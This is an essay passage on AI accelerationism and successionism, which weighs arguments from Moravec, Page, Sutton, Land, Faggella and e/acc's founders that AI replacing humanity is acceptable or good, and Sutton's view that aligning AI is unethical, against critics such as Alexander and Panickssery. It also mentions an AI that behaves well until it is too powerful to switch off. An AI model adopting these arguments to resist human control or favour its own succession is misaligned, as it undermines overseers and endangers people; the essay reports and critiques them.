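Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is as hopeful about AI as anything Andreessen has written. Amodei thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, cure most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also hopes it will relieve mental illness, reduce poverty and strengthen democracy. He says he usually talks about risks because he thinks they are what stands between humanity and this future.

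This is the most optimistic form of the AI exception, but it gives accelerationists a strong reply. If AI can deliver ten years of medical progress in one, as Amodei forecasts, then a one-year delay from the slowdown he has since called for would postpone a decade of cures. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, argued against that slowdown at a San Francisco conference in September 2026 and advised developers to "run as fast as you can".

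The essay is also open to the objection about central power. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to get well ahead in AI by scaling up quickly and restricting their rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperate. He thinks this would protect democracy. Buterin had already questioned similar confidence about military technology among e/acc's supporters. He asked whether they had to be "America maximalist" and trust the country's future governments as well as its present one, and the same question applies to Amodei's coalition.

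### Resilience instead of two camps

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between speeding AI up and protecting society as it is. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether she takes seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as laws, habits and organisations. They accuse many AI executives of ignoring the bottlenecks, along with critics who rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities, because both groups assume that more capable AI would overcome every obstacle. Other people recognise the bottlenecks but want to preserve them, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

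Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions instead. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4. Halving the length of trials without AI brings it to 7, and doing both brings it to 3.4.

They cite *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of ignoring bottlenecks, which is not quite fair, because Amodei lists several in the essay, including human laws and the time experiments take. He expects AI to overcome many of them, partly because a drug that works very well needs less testing than one that barely works. So the disagreement is about how quickly the bottlenecks will be overcome.

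The evidence on AI's abilities is mixed. Buterin (2026) points out in *Contra Scott on SURA* that AI has gone from powering chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about two years. But anyone with the right software can check a proof, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap in AI's performance between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. They also report that expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced.

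Kapoor and Narayanan want many defences against the risks, of which alignment is only one, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. Accelerationists should like their plans for faster drug trials, but might object that resilience is so broad that officials could use it to justify almost any rule. Safety advocates have a more serious objection, which is that resilience means recovering from harm, and humanity can't recover from extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan anticipated part of this disagreement in an earlier essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. People who find that picture realistic will want more than resilience.

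### Where the programmes conflict

The most heated disagreement is over whether careful companies should race. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, whose argument about betting supports the AI exception, criticised a strategy called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters urge employees who think their AI company is reckless to leave and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open an alternative he called Plan C, in which safety-minded companies

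1. get as far ahead of less careful rivals as they can;
2. pause when their AI is about to become dangerous;
3. use the lead to make it safe;
4. release it just before the rivals catch up.

Buterin, who counts Alexander among his heroes, replied that this is much the same as the cruder plan of racing so that America wins. In both, people who think they are the good side accelerate to stop the bad side. He invoked Alexander's own earlier distinction between weapons that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. Buterin puts racing in the second group, because a careless company can use the same excuse and may sincerely believe it.

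That is a good reason to distrust Plan C, but it doesn't answer Alexander's practical worry that careless companies will lead if only the careful ones stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, takes the simpler view that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should usually stop, and then tell others to stop. He adds that Alexander still supports a global pause, so their practical differences are smaller than they look.

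The programmes differ even more on open models. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin wants wider access to open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Under Plan C, the leading company can work on safety only for as long as it stays ahead. If it is six months ahead and open models help its rivals catch up in three, it loses half of that time. Buterin would accept this because he fears a monopoly, but someone who thinks alignment needs those six months would see wider access as a new danger.

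Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that would work even then. Their position is close to Buterin's on clean air and secure software, and further from those of Bostrom and Amodei, whose plans depend more on who reaches superintelligence first and how long before anyone else.

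## Who wants AI to succeed humanity, and why?

All of these programmes are meant to keep people alive and, for the most part, in charge, but some of AI's keenest supporters do not share that aim. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes a family of ideologies in which this replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) adds that successionists think it wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values, because it could become morally superior to people.

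The word covers positions of very different strength:

| Position | What the person thinks or does | Is it successionism? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Expects AI to replace humanity | Not on its own |
| Accepting | Could live with the replacement, perhaps as a last resort | Yes, in a weak form |
| Preferring under conditions | Would choose it if the successor had certain qualities | Yes |
| Working for it | Tries to bring it about | Yes, in the strongest form |

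Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to replace humanity if anyone builds it, but he doesn't want that to happen, so he campaigns against building it. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) support an AI successor only as a last resort. They argue that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that people should prevent human extinction. But if a virus or climate change were about to end the species anyway, they argue, an AI successor might preserve that value and pass it on.

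"Replace" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people lose power, gradually die out, or are killed. An essay from Forethought argues for handing decisions to AIs that think about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, because such AIs would probably be wiser and more virtuous than people. Under that proposal, people would lose control but stay alive. Successionists often don't say which of the three they mean.

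### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early and cheerful successionist. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Human culture already depends less and less on genes, he argued, because people store so much of it in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he argued, they can carry on the culture without people or human DNA.

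Moravec later gave the writer Charles Platt a timetable, which Platt reported in *Superhumanism*. Moravec expected general-purpose robots to clean bathrooms and repair cars by about 2010, learn from experience by 2020 and plan ahead by 2030. By about 2040, he thought, robots would do every job at least as well as people, and a tax on automated companies would fund a pension for everyone from birth. The 2010 date was far too early, since AI still runs household robots badly.

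Moravec did not think the comfortable retirement would last. He expected companies to move some of their robots into space, which has minerals and sunlight but no regulations. Sooner or later one of these companies would go bankrupt and leave its robots unsupervised. They would become what he called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", which would compete, evolve and turn everything within reach into more machines. This did not frighten him, partly because he hoped people could transfer their own minds to machines.

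Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called Moravec's book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the singularity, praised Moravec, saying that he "puts the rest of the technological optimists to shame". Vinge thus treated support for the end of human dominance as an extreme form of techno-optimism, though most of today's techno-optimists would call that outcome a disaster.

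### Page and Musk

The best-known quarrel about succession took place at a party Elon Musk co-hosted in Napa Valley in July 2015. Max Tegmark, a guest, recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) a long argument between Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He was confident that things would go well if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, and he worried that "AI paranoia" would delay this future.

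Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page sometimes called him a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist"). The philosopher Peter Singer had popularized the word in the 1970s for people who discount the suffering of animals. Page used it for someone who thinks less of a living thing because it is made of silicon instead of carbon.

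Musk tells a harsher version, which he repeated under oath in April 2026 in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he testified he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

In Tegmark's account, Page thinks the danger is small, while in Musk's he accepts human extinction. By other accounts, Page expected people to merge with the machines. Tegmark wrote much closer to the event, but he was hardly neutral, since Musk had promised money that January for a research programme run by Tegmark's institute. Musk had an obvious interest in persuading the jury that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. Page very likely wanted digital life to inherit the galaxy, but it is much less certain that he would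 have accepted human deaths to bring that about.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk also told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". The insult may have finally prompted Musk to help start OpenAI, but his promise to pay for safety research shows that he was worried about AI at least six months before the party.

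### A symposium in New York

Ten years later, in September 2025, successionists had their own event. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "worthy successor", meaning an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox sent a reporter, who agreed to name only the keynote speakers. Faggella told the audience that people could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or they could "ask the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further, and the audience applauded loudly.

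Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about how much of humanity should survive. Some were transhumanists who wanted to keep some version of the species going through longer lives, better minds and eventually uploading. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then to direct its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said humans need not survive at all, and that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with it. He thought the human spirit would live on in some sense because AI had learned from human writing.

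Vox concludes from the symposium's guest list, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy, that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. But attending the symposium doesn't mean agreeing with successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who attended, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella was right, the view is rare, although it can still matter if the people who hold it build AI.

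Faggella wants AI to succeed humanity only if it is a worthy successor. His podcast series, which includes *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, an interview with the alignment researcher Joe Carlsmith, covers how people should define and create one. Successionism doesn't imply accelerationism, because someone who wants a worthy successor has a reason to go slowly: one built in a hurry may turn out to be unworthy.

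### The argument that nobody can prevent it

Richard Sutton makes the clearest case that succession is coming whether people like it or not. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. Humanity has no government or shared point of view that could decide how the world should be run.
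2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. A world run by augmented humans would still have people in it.

Sutton called all four steps "clear and sure to happen". But someone who is 90% sure of each step, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 66% sure of all four. Safety advocates also hope to change the first step through an international treaty, which would let governments act together on this one question even if they agreed on nothing else.

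This is a prediction, but Sutton adds that people should think positively about what they cannot prevent, and he gives separate reasons to welcome succession. He sees AI as the success of people's attempt, over thousands of years, to understand their own minds. He also divides the history of the universe into stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which copies itself without understanding how it works. In his account, life is now giving rise to designed things, which will design others. In a summary of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton writes that people should embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

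He also thinks change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If succession will happen whatever people decide, it will be imposed on those who object.

Nick Land, whose account of capitalism the founders of e/acc borrowed, has a bleaker version. He wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future", and he thinks competition forces the result. A company or an army that hands a decision to a machine gains a small advantage over one that leaves it to a person, so its rivals have to do the same. In Land's account, people end up serving the growth of machines they built to serve them. Each step may look sensible on its own. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* describes a start-up founder who said he was on humanity's side against the machines, yet gave algorithms key decisions because he thought people were too easy to corrupt.

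When a Palladium essayist told Land that the system should continue to serve human purposes, Land politely called the essayist a monkey socialist. He either doesn't care whether people should be replaced or welcomes it, because he values intelligence more than the animals that currently have it.

### The argument that loyalty to humans is a prejudice

Page's insult was a short form of a moral argument, which in full might go like this:

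1. It is wrong to favour one being over another because of a trait that has no moral importance.
2. Being made of flesh, or belonging to the human species, is such a trait.
3. Some future AIs will have the traits that do matter, such as consciousness, hopes and plans.
4. So it will be wrong to favour humans over those AIs.

Moravec made an argument for the second premise as a schoolboy, after a classmate told him that no machine could be truly human. He suggested replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. If the person keeps behaving the same way, it is hard to say which cell's loss ended her humanity.

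In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord similarly call it "awfully anthropocentric" to hold that human enhancement is the only moral path. They expect later generations to see that view much as people now see geocentrism, the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that if every species had feared the ones that branched off from it, human intelligence would never have evolved. The comparison with geocentrism is weaker than the comparison with prejudice, because astronomers could show by observation that the Earth moves, but observation can't show whose lives matter most.

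Sutton extends the charge to the people who try to control AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which he said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. On this view, alignment is wrong because its purpose is to make an AI want what its owners want.

If the argument works, it supports only equal treatment, not succession. Someone who opposes favouring one nation over another doesn't usually think either should hand over its territory and disappear. Page therefore needed a further premise, that digital minds are better suited to the future than people. He supplied it when he said that only digital life could spread through the galaxy.

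### The argument that AIs would be our children

Moravec preferred to appeal to parental feeling. He wrote in a later book, *Robot*, that intelligent machines "will grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values", which makes them "children of our minds". Most parents hope their children will outdo them, and do not think it a tragedy that the children will one day have the world to themselves. Moravec's argument is that people should want the same for intelligent machines.

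The argument depends on the machines sharing human values, but Moravec's own story gives a reason to doubt they would. In his account, the robots that inherit the solar system come from machines that a bankrupt company abandoned in space, and that were then shaped by competition outside human control.

Sutton told Patel that people partly choose whether to call AIs their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or call them strangers and be horrified. Patel suggested that people should at least give these offspring good values, as parents do. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. He was wary of "entitlement", the feeling that because humans were here first, things should always go their way. He also thinks humanity's record so far is poor, which makes him more open to change than someone who likes the world as it is.

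### The argument from greater value

Faggella relies mainly on a fourth argument, which asks the most of people:

1. What matters in the end is conscious experience and other kinds of moral value, whoever has them.
2. AI could have far more of these than humans can, and could carry them much further into space.
3. The future should go to whoever can fill it with the most value.
4. So if humanity and such an AI cannot both have the future, the AI should have it.

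The second premise has some support from physics. Human bodies need air, food and protection from radiation, and most of the energy in the universe is very far from Earth. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* concludes that consciousness will have to move into "non-biological substrates" to reach the stars. Jezos called himself a post-humanist for this reason, and wanted people to work directly on technology that would hasten the move. This puts the *Notes* in the strongest category, though moving consciousness into machines could mean either uploading people or replacing them. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a blunter line from the movement's website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure."

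An older version of the argument starts from how bad human life is. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, discusses *Beyond Humanity*, in which the biologist Gregory Paul and the AI expert Earl Cox wrote, "First we suffer, then we die." They wanted minds to leave the body behind so that neither suffering nor death would be necessary.

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding the argument is. Suppose that an AI civilisation would contain *k* times as much value as a human one if its members were conscious, and none if they were not. Let *q* be the chance that they would be conscious. Someone who wants the most value on average should then prefer the AI civilisation whenever

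*q* × *k* > 1

If *k* is 1,000, a chance of consciousness above 0.1% is enough. Bostrom reasoned similarly when he counted the trillions of lives that could fill the Virgo Supercluster. The huge numbers that make extinction look terrible can therefore also make replacement look attractive, as long as the replacements matter morally. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* argued that anyone who says exactly what gives human life its value has to allow that something else might have more of it.

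Jezos and bayeslord treat *q* as close to 1. They write that "zombie" intelligences, which would think without feeling anything, are not a worry because conscious ones would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and Alexander doubts it. Consciousness might come with any sufficiently complex information processing, or with only a few kinds, and an efficient AI might do without it. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, separate individuals that cared about things like art and philosophy and did not take over by force. He doesn't expect such AIs to appear by default, and he thinks creating them would take the same work as making AI trustworthy. So he can accept some kinds of succession and still want what AI safety advocates want now.

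### Who gave up on transhumanism?

Successionists can make their own version of the charge of desertion, that Yudkowsky's circle looked forward to minds greater than any human's but stopped when transcending humanity meant giving up their own place at the top. At the New York symposium, Faggella called it silly to try to preserve the species as it is.

The founders of e/acc had a different complaint, that transhumanism itself was too attached to humans. They contrasted it with their own lack of allegiance to biology. On that view, safety advocates who remain transhumanists never went far enough, but they didn't betray anything.

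The accusation fits some people better than others. Vox quotes Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which speaks of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human", and takes him to favour curing disease but not upgrading the species. The pope never promised to transcend biology, though, so he can't have betrayed that goal. Yudkowsky did promise it, but neither he nor Musk is defending the human form as it is. Yudkowsky still wants immortality and more intelligent humans. Musk, whom Page accused of prejudice against machines, told the court that his brain-implant company Neuralink aims at "AI-human symbiosis".

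Some safety advocates may even be conditional successionists. *Why I am not a successionist* complains that a large part of the AI safety community would endorse replacing humanity with a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI, and would prefer this to a slower future in which their actual descendants settled other planets. This is the writer's impression, not a survey finding. If it is right, many of the people successionists accuse of clinging to humanity disagree with them mainly about which AI deserves to take over and how to tell.

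Transhumanists have traditionally proposed to avoid the choice by merging with AI and keeping up with it. Alexander thinks this will not happen by default. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could have implanted some of them. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time surgeons can merge a brain with an AI, the brain will be no more useful to the AI than the grandmaster is to the chess program. If he is right, a transhumanist who wants to keep up with AI has a reason to slow it down.

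### Accelerationists who want people in charge

Many accelerationists reject succession or have never thought about it. An essayist in Palladium divided the accelerationists he had questioned into "naive optimists", who believe that AI will be wonderful because technology always has been, and "honest extinctionists", who agree with Yudkowsky that AI will replace humanity but want to speed it up anyway. He found that the optimists showed little curiosity about how anyone would control a superintelligence.

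Marc Andreessen belongs with the optimists, since his manifesto describes machines that work for people. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, puts Andreessen in a camp that expects advanced AI to bring a golden age of abundance instead of killing everyone.

Vox nonetheless counts Andreessen among the "tech heavyweights" who support the successionist vision, because he named e/acc's founders as patron saints. It also cites Garry Tan, who put "e/acc" in his online biography and invested in Verdon's company, and Sam Altman, who told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me." None of this shows that any of the three wants AI to replace people. Altman's remark reads like a joke, and Tan and Andreessen admired the movement for its optimism. All three clearly share the founders' wish to build AI quickly, but people can want that while expecting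 opposite things from it.

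## Have accelerationists abandoned humanity?

AI safety advocates have countered the charge of betrayal by arguing that progress is supposed to be for people, so a movement that would accept human extinction has no claim to speak for it. Critics outside the safety camp make a similar argument. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes a "pro-extinctionist ideology" among powerful people in Silicon Valley, who would let "posthuman" beings replace our species, and it names Larry Page as one of them.

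Zvi Mowshowitz made this charge against Guillaume Verdon in December 2023, soon after Forbes revealed Verdon's name, a decision Mowshowitz also attacked. He wrote that Verdon supported things Verdon himself thought likely to kill everyone, and that Verdon believed this "would be good, actually". In *AI #41*, his newsletter that week, Mowshowitz called Verdon "cool with human extinction" and took this as a bad sign for the safety of Verdon's chip company, Extropic. But he also quoted the safety researcher Davidad, who thought Extropic's technology was probably safer than Anthropic's, despite the "strikingly reversed intentions" of the people at the two companies.

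Verdon's own account is less stark than Mowshowitz's. In their 2026 interview, Hsu asked him what he would say to someone for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution had selected for it, but thought people should also try to look at the contest from outside. He expected some people to stay as they are and slowly die out, some to redesign their genes, and some to merge with machines. Other minds would be machines with no tie to people. "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening," he said.

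He also said that he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" and hoped to avoid a war between people and machines. He called the human body "totally underexplored" and suggested that AI could help redesign people to live on Mars. He treats the disappearance of ordinary humans as an acceptable result of a process he wants to speed up, which is enough to support the counter-charge even though he isn't trying to get anyone killed.

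It is harder to say how firmly Verdon holds this view. He debated Connor Leahy, a safety advocate, and Mowshowitz's *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* describes three versions of him: a reasonable one, one who shifts between modest and extreme claims, and an abusive one who appears on Twitter but did not appear in the debate. At least once, the reasonable Verdon conceded that capturing energy and growing were not the only things he valued for their own sake.

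### How many accelerationists agree with him?

Mowshowitz limited his accusation to part of the movement. He wrote that, according to surveys, "perhaps roughly 15%" of people willing to put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed their founder's position. This seems to be the only figure available, and he did not give the surveys' wording, the number of respondents or how they were recruited. If 100 randomly chosen people had answered, sampling error alone would put the true share anywhere between about 8% and 22%.

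People who answer surveys about a Twitter movement are unlikely to be a random sample, and e/acc began partly as a joke. Some followers would say yes to annoy people who fear AI, while others might say no because they know their real view sounds monstrous. The wording would also matter a lot, since "replacement" could mean a massacre or a slow decline in the birth rate. The estimate is three years old and covers only people who used one label, not everyone who wants AI to develop quickly. It is good enough to support Mowshowitz's conclusion that most people with "e/acc" in their profiles did not share the view, but too imprecise to show whether one in five or one in twenty did.

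Many accelerationists joined for other reasons. According to The New Atlantis, the label became popular with technologists who did not work on AI and were reacting to public hostility towards the technology industry. The Independent calls e/acc "a deliberately fragmented philosophy" whose supporters care more about what they oppose than about agreeing on every point. It also quotes a supporter named Pandey, who argued that machines replacing biological humans would be evolution rather than "extinction". But it could be both, since many species have gone extinct in the course of evolution.

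Mowshowitz believed most people who used the label wanted humanity to survive but had not thought the matter through, and he urged them to drop the label and state their own views. This is a reasonable request, because someone who promotes a movement lends some support to its whole manifesto, including the parts she has not read.

Safety advocates have sometimes made the accusation too freely. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, told people to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone, not the last one" on the universe's path towards greater complexity. The AI researcher Andrew Critch took this as support for human extinction. In the comments on *AI #40*, an earlier issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, one reader objected that the remark doesn't imply this, since people could live alongside something more complex than themselves. The reader asked for more hesitation before accusing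 others of "wanting omnicide".

Another reader supplied the two missing steps, that more capable machines would end up in control and that losing control would be fatal to people. Critch believes both, but Schmidhuber may not. A third reader recalled that Schmidhuber had once expected superintelligent machines to pay about as much attention to people as people pay to ants, and thought this lack of interest would protect us. That view is complacent about human survival, but it isn't a wish for people to die.

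### Would markets keep AI on humanity's side?

The usual accelerationist defence is that the question of extinction won't arise because markets will keep AI beneficial. One defender of Verdon called e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy for this reason. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People pay for AI that helps them and stop paying for AI that harms them.
2. Developers who want to survive therefore build helpful AI.
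3. Even a self-interested AI would gain more from trading with people than from killing them.
4. If many AIs have similar abilities, they will keep one another in check.
5. So building AI faster brings the benefits sooner and endangers nobody.

Verdon made most of these points to Hsu. He said that capitalism turns self-interest into "emergent altruism" and can align very different kinds of intelligence, as shown by companies, which already combine people and computers. He also thought safety advocates wrongly imagine machines as greedy, frightened humans. He said today's systems start up with a set of notes, do some work and shut down, with little or no interest in their own survival.

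The first two steps are true of most products. A company whose AI deletes its customers' files will lose those customers. But customers punish a company for harm only when they notice it, suffer from it and can go elsewhere. Someone who uses an AI agent to attack a competitor may be happy with the product. And if an AI behaves well until it is too powerful to switch off, it will be too late for customers to punish its maker by leaving.

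The third step relies on comparative advantage, the economic idea that both parties can gain when each specialises in what it does relatively best, even if one is better at everything. The idea is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Suppose a woman needs food, land and energy worth $20 a day, and a machine can do her job for $15 a day. She can still find work at $15, but she will starve. A machine that could put her land and energy to better use would gain more from taking them than from trading with her.

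Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some work, but it was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

An accelerationist can reply that people, unlike horses, own property. If they own the machines, they can live on the profits when their labour is worth nothing. That might work very well, but only while the machines and whoever commands them respect human property rights. This reply therefore depends on people staying in control, which is the point in dispute.

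Verdon himself doesn't fully trust the market. He told Hsu that Anthropic seemed to be close to creating a "nefarious singleton AI", meaning a single system that dominates everyone, "even though that's not what the market wants". If one of the industry's most successful companies can do that, market demand doesn't reliably stop dangerous AI. He also accepted that developers could build machines that want to survive, and warned that people who threaten to bomb data centres might then provoke a conflict. These are reasons to care how AI develops as well as how fast. Verdon gives another when he asks for power to be spread among many developers.

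The defence is most convincing for AI that never becomes much more capable than people. Rob Bensinger, who works on AI risk, has argued that hardly anyone expects AI to be both extremely powerful and safe, and that people who call it safe mostly doubt it will be that powerful. In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz thought this claim was overstated but underrated. It clears many accelerationists of the charge of abandoning humanity, because they don't expect AI capable of replacing it, but the founders of e/acc do expect such AI and so aren't cleared.

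### Is the dispute about facts or values?

Eliezer Yudkowsky was not sure what he and Verdon would debate. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thought they agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes, but that he would call the result terrible and Verdon would call it good. If so, no discovery about AI could settle their disagreement, not even stronger evidence that superintelligence would replace humanity.

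Yudkowsky and the founders of e/acc probably have different outcomes in mind. Yudkowsky fears a future that contains nothing of value. The founders of e/acc predicted in 2022 that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones, so the future they welcomed was full of conscious experience. One reader of Mowshowitz's article thought this prediction was a central point of disagreement and regretted that the two sides had hardly discussed it.

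For the dispute to be about facts, Yudkowsky wrote, an accelerationist would have to predict that AIs of almost any design will care about other conscious minds, and say that she would back off if convinced otherwise. Another reader replied that this was, with some caveats, "pretty much what I actually believe", and rejected the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. So at least one of Yudkowsky's opponents shares his values but disagrees with his forecast.

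His test is useful for anyone who wants to speed up. Suppose scientists proved tomorrow that the machines would feel nothing. Someone who then wanted to slow down would only have been mistaken about the machines, while someone who wanted to carry on would have different values from most of humanity. Verdon's favourite measure of progress is the amount of energy a civilisation uses, whether or not that civilisation is conscious, so by that measure alone he should carry on. But he and his co-author wrote of spreading "the light of consciousness" to the stars, and he conceded to Leahy that energy was not everything. His values may therefore be closer to Yudkowsky's than that measure suggests.

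Part of the difference is trust. Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky a "deep atheist", meaning someone who fundamentally mistrusts Nature and bare intelligence, and so sees no reason why either should produce kindness. Verdon told Hsu that things tend to get better "on a sufficient timescale", with occasional fluctuations. The history of life gives both views some support, since evolution produced parents who die for their children and wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. But if humanity is lost in one of Verdon's fluctuations, a better world a million years later will not help the people who were lost.

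### What would a successor need?

Scott Alexander can imagine taking either side. In *Should The Future Be Human?* he describes two futures. In the happy one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, squabble about politics, make art that people could not understand and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, an AI that wants only paperclips kills everyone, turns the galaxy into paperclips and erases the records of human history to use their atoms. He expects something in between, and whether he would call it a catastrophe depends on the details.

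He wants successors to be separate individuals as well as conscious, and points out that a million copies of one model might work together more like a hive mind than a nation. He is unsure whether they would have art. A machine that wants paperclips will still study physics, because physics helps it make them. But if people make art largely to impress one another, a machine with a different sort of self may never make any, and music may be an accident of how the human brain is built.

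A successionist can answer that this list is parochial. If bats could write philosophy, they might consider a world without echolocation hardly worth living in. That reply is fair about music but much less convincing about consciousness. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal for AI successors as a last resort, asks how many people would choose extra years of life spent like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they became brilliant at chess or the piano. It also imagines a world of programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go champion, all advancing their subjects with nobody there to notice. Few people would want the extra years or see much value in such a world.

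Some philosophers would defend the sleepwalker's life because they think knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good for someone even apart from how they feel. The commentary treats this view as a serious possibility, but questions whether these goods would be worth much if nobody ever experienced anything. It argues that the case for successors is far stronger if they are conscious and inherit humanity's better qualities. It also argues that an AI that had escaped human control would be unlikely to meet these conditions, because its makers would have built it as a tool. As an example of a poor successor, it cites Stuart Russell's hypothetical system that gives everybody cancer in order to find a cure faster.

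Alexander admits that even a perfect successor would leave him uneasy. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Yet if people could destroy the fleet with a computer virus, he bets that even Larry Page would want them to. Alexander finds it odd to call this preference speciesism, since he thinks nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He thinks everyone has a right to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who ignore it are "not as superior to us as they think".

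The argument works against replacement by force, and a successionist can accept all of it. If people gradually had fewer children because they preferred the company of machines, no one's rights would be violated. Alexander's own happy story allows for humans dying out in that way, so objecting to that ending as sad requires a different argument.

### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, concedes to the successionists that it would be hard to justify a theory of value in which only biological humans count. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her own family to strangers with the same qualities. She would not agree to the killing or sterilisation of her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks accepting successionism would mean agreeing to something similar.

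The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar argument in an essay on "the human prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who get to know humanity and conclude that the universe would be better without it. He thought anyone who agreed with them would have misunderstood the situation, in which the only question left is which side you are on. His aliens are harder to dismiss than Alexander's because they have good motives.

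Panickssery accepts slow change to the species in which each generation grows out of the one before and endorses the next, as humans grew out of apes. She contrasts this with a thought experiment in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but they are not the chimpanzees' descendants. She might even accept uploaded humans who evolved at great speed inside a computer, as long as every generation truly lived.

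The most serious objection to Panickssery's argument is that a preference can be natural and still be wrong. One reader replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him and worked hard to suppress it. Racists also say they prefer their own kind. Panickssery's defence is that most people allow a mother to favour her children, but not to kill the neighbours for their benefit. Her argument requires only the first kind of partiality, because the people she wants to protect already exist and are asking not to be removed. It would not justify mistreating conscious AIs if people created them.

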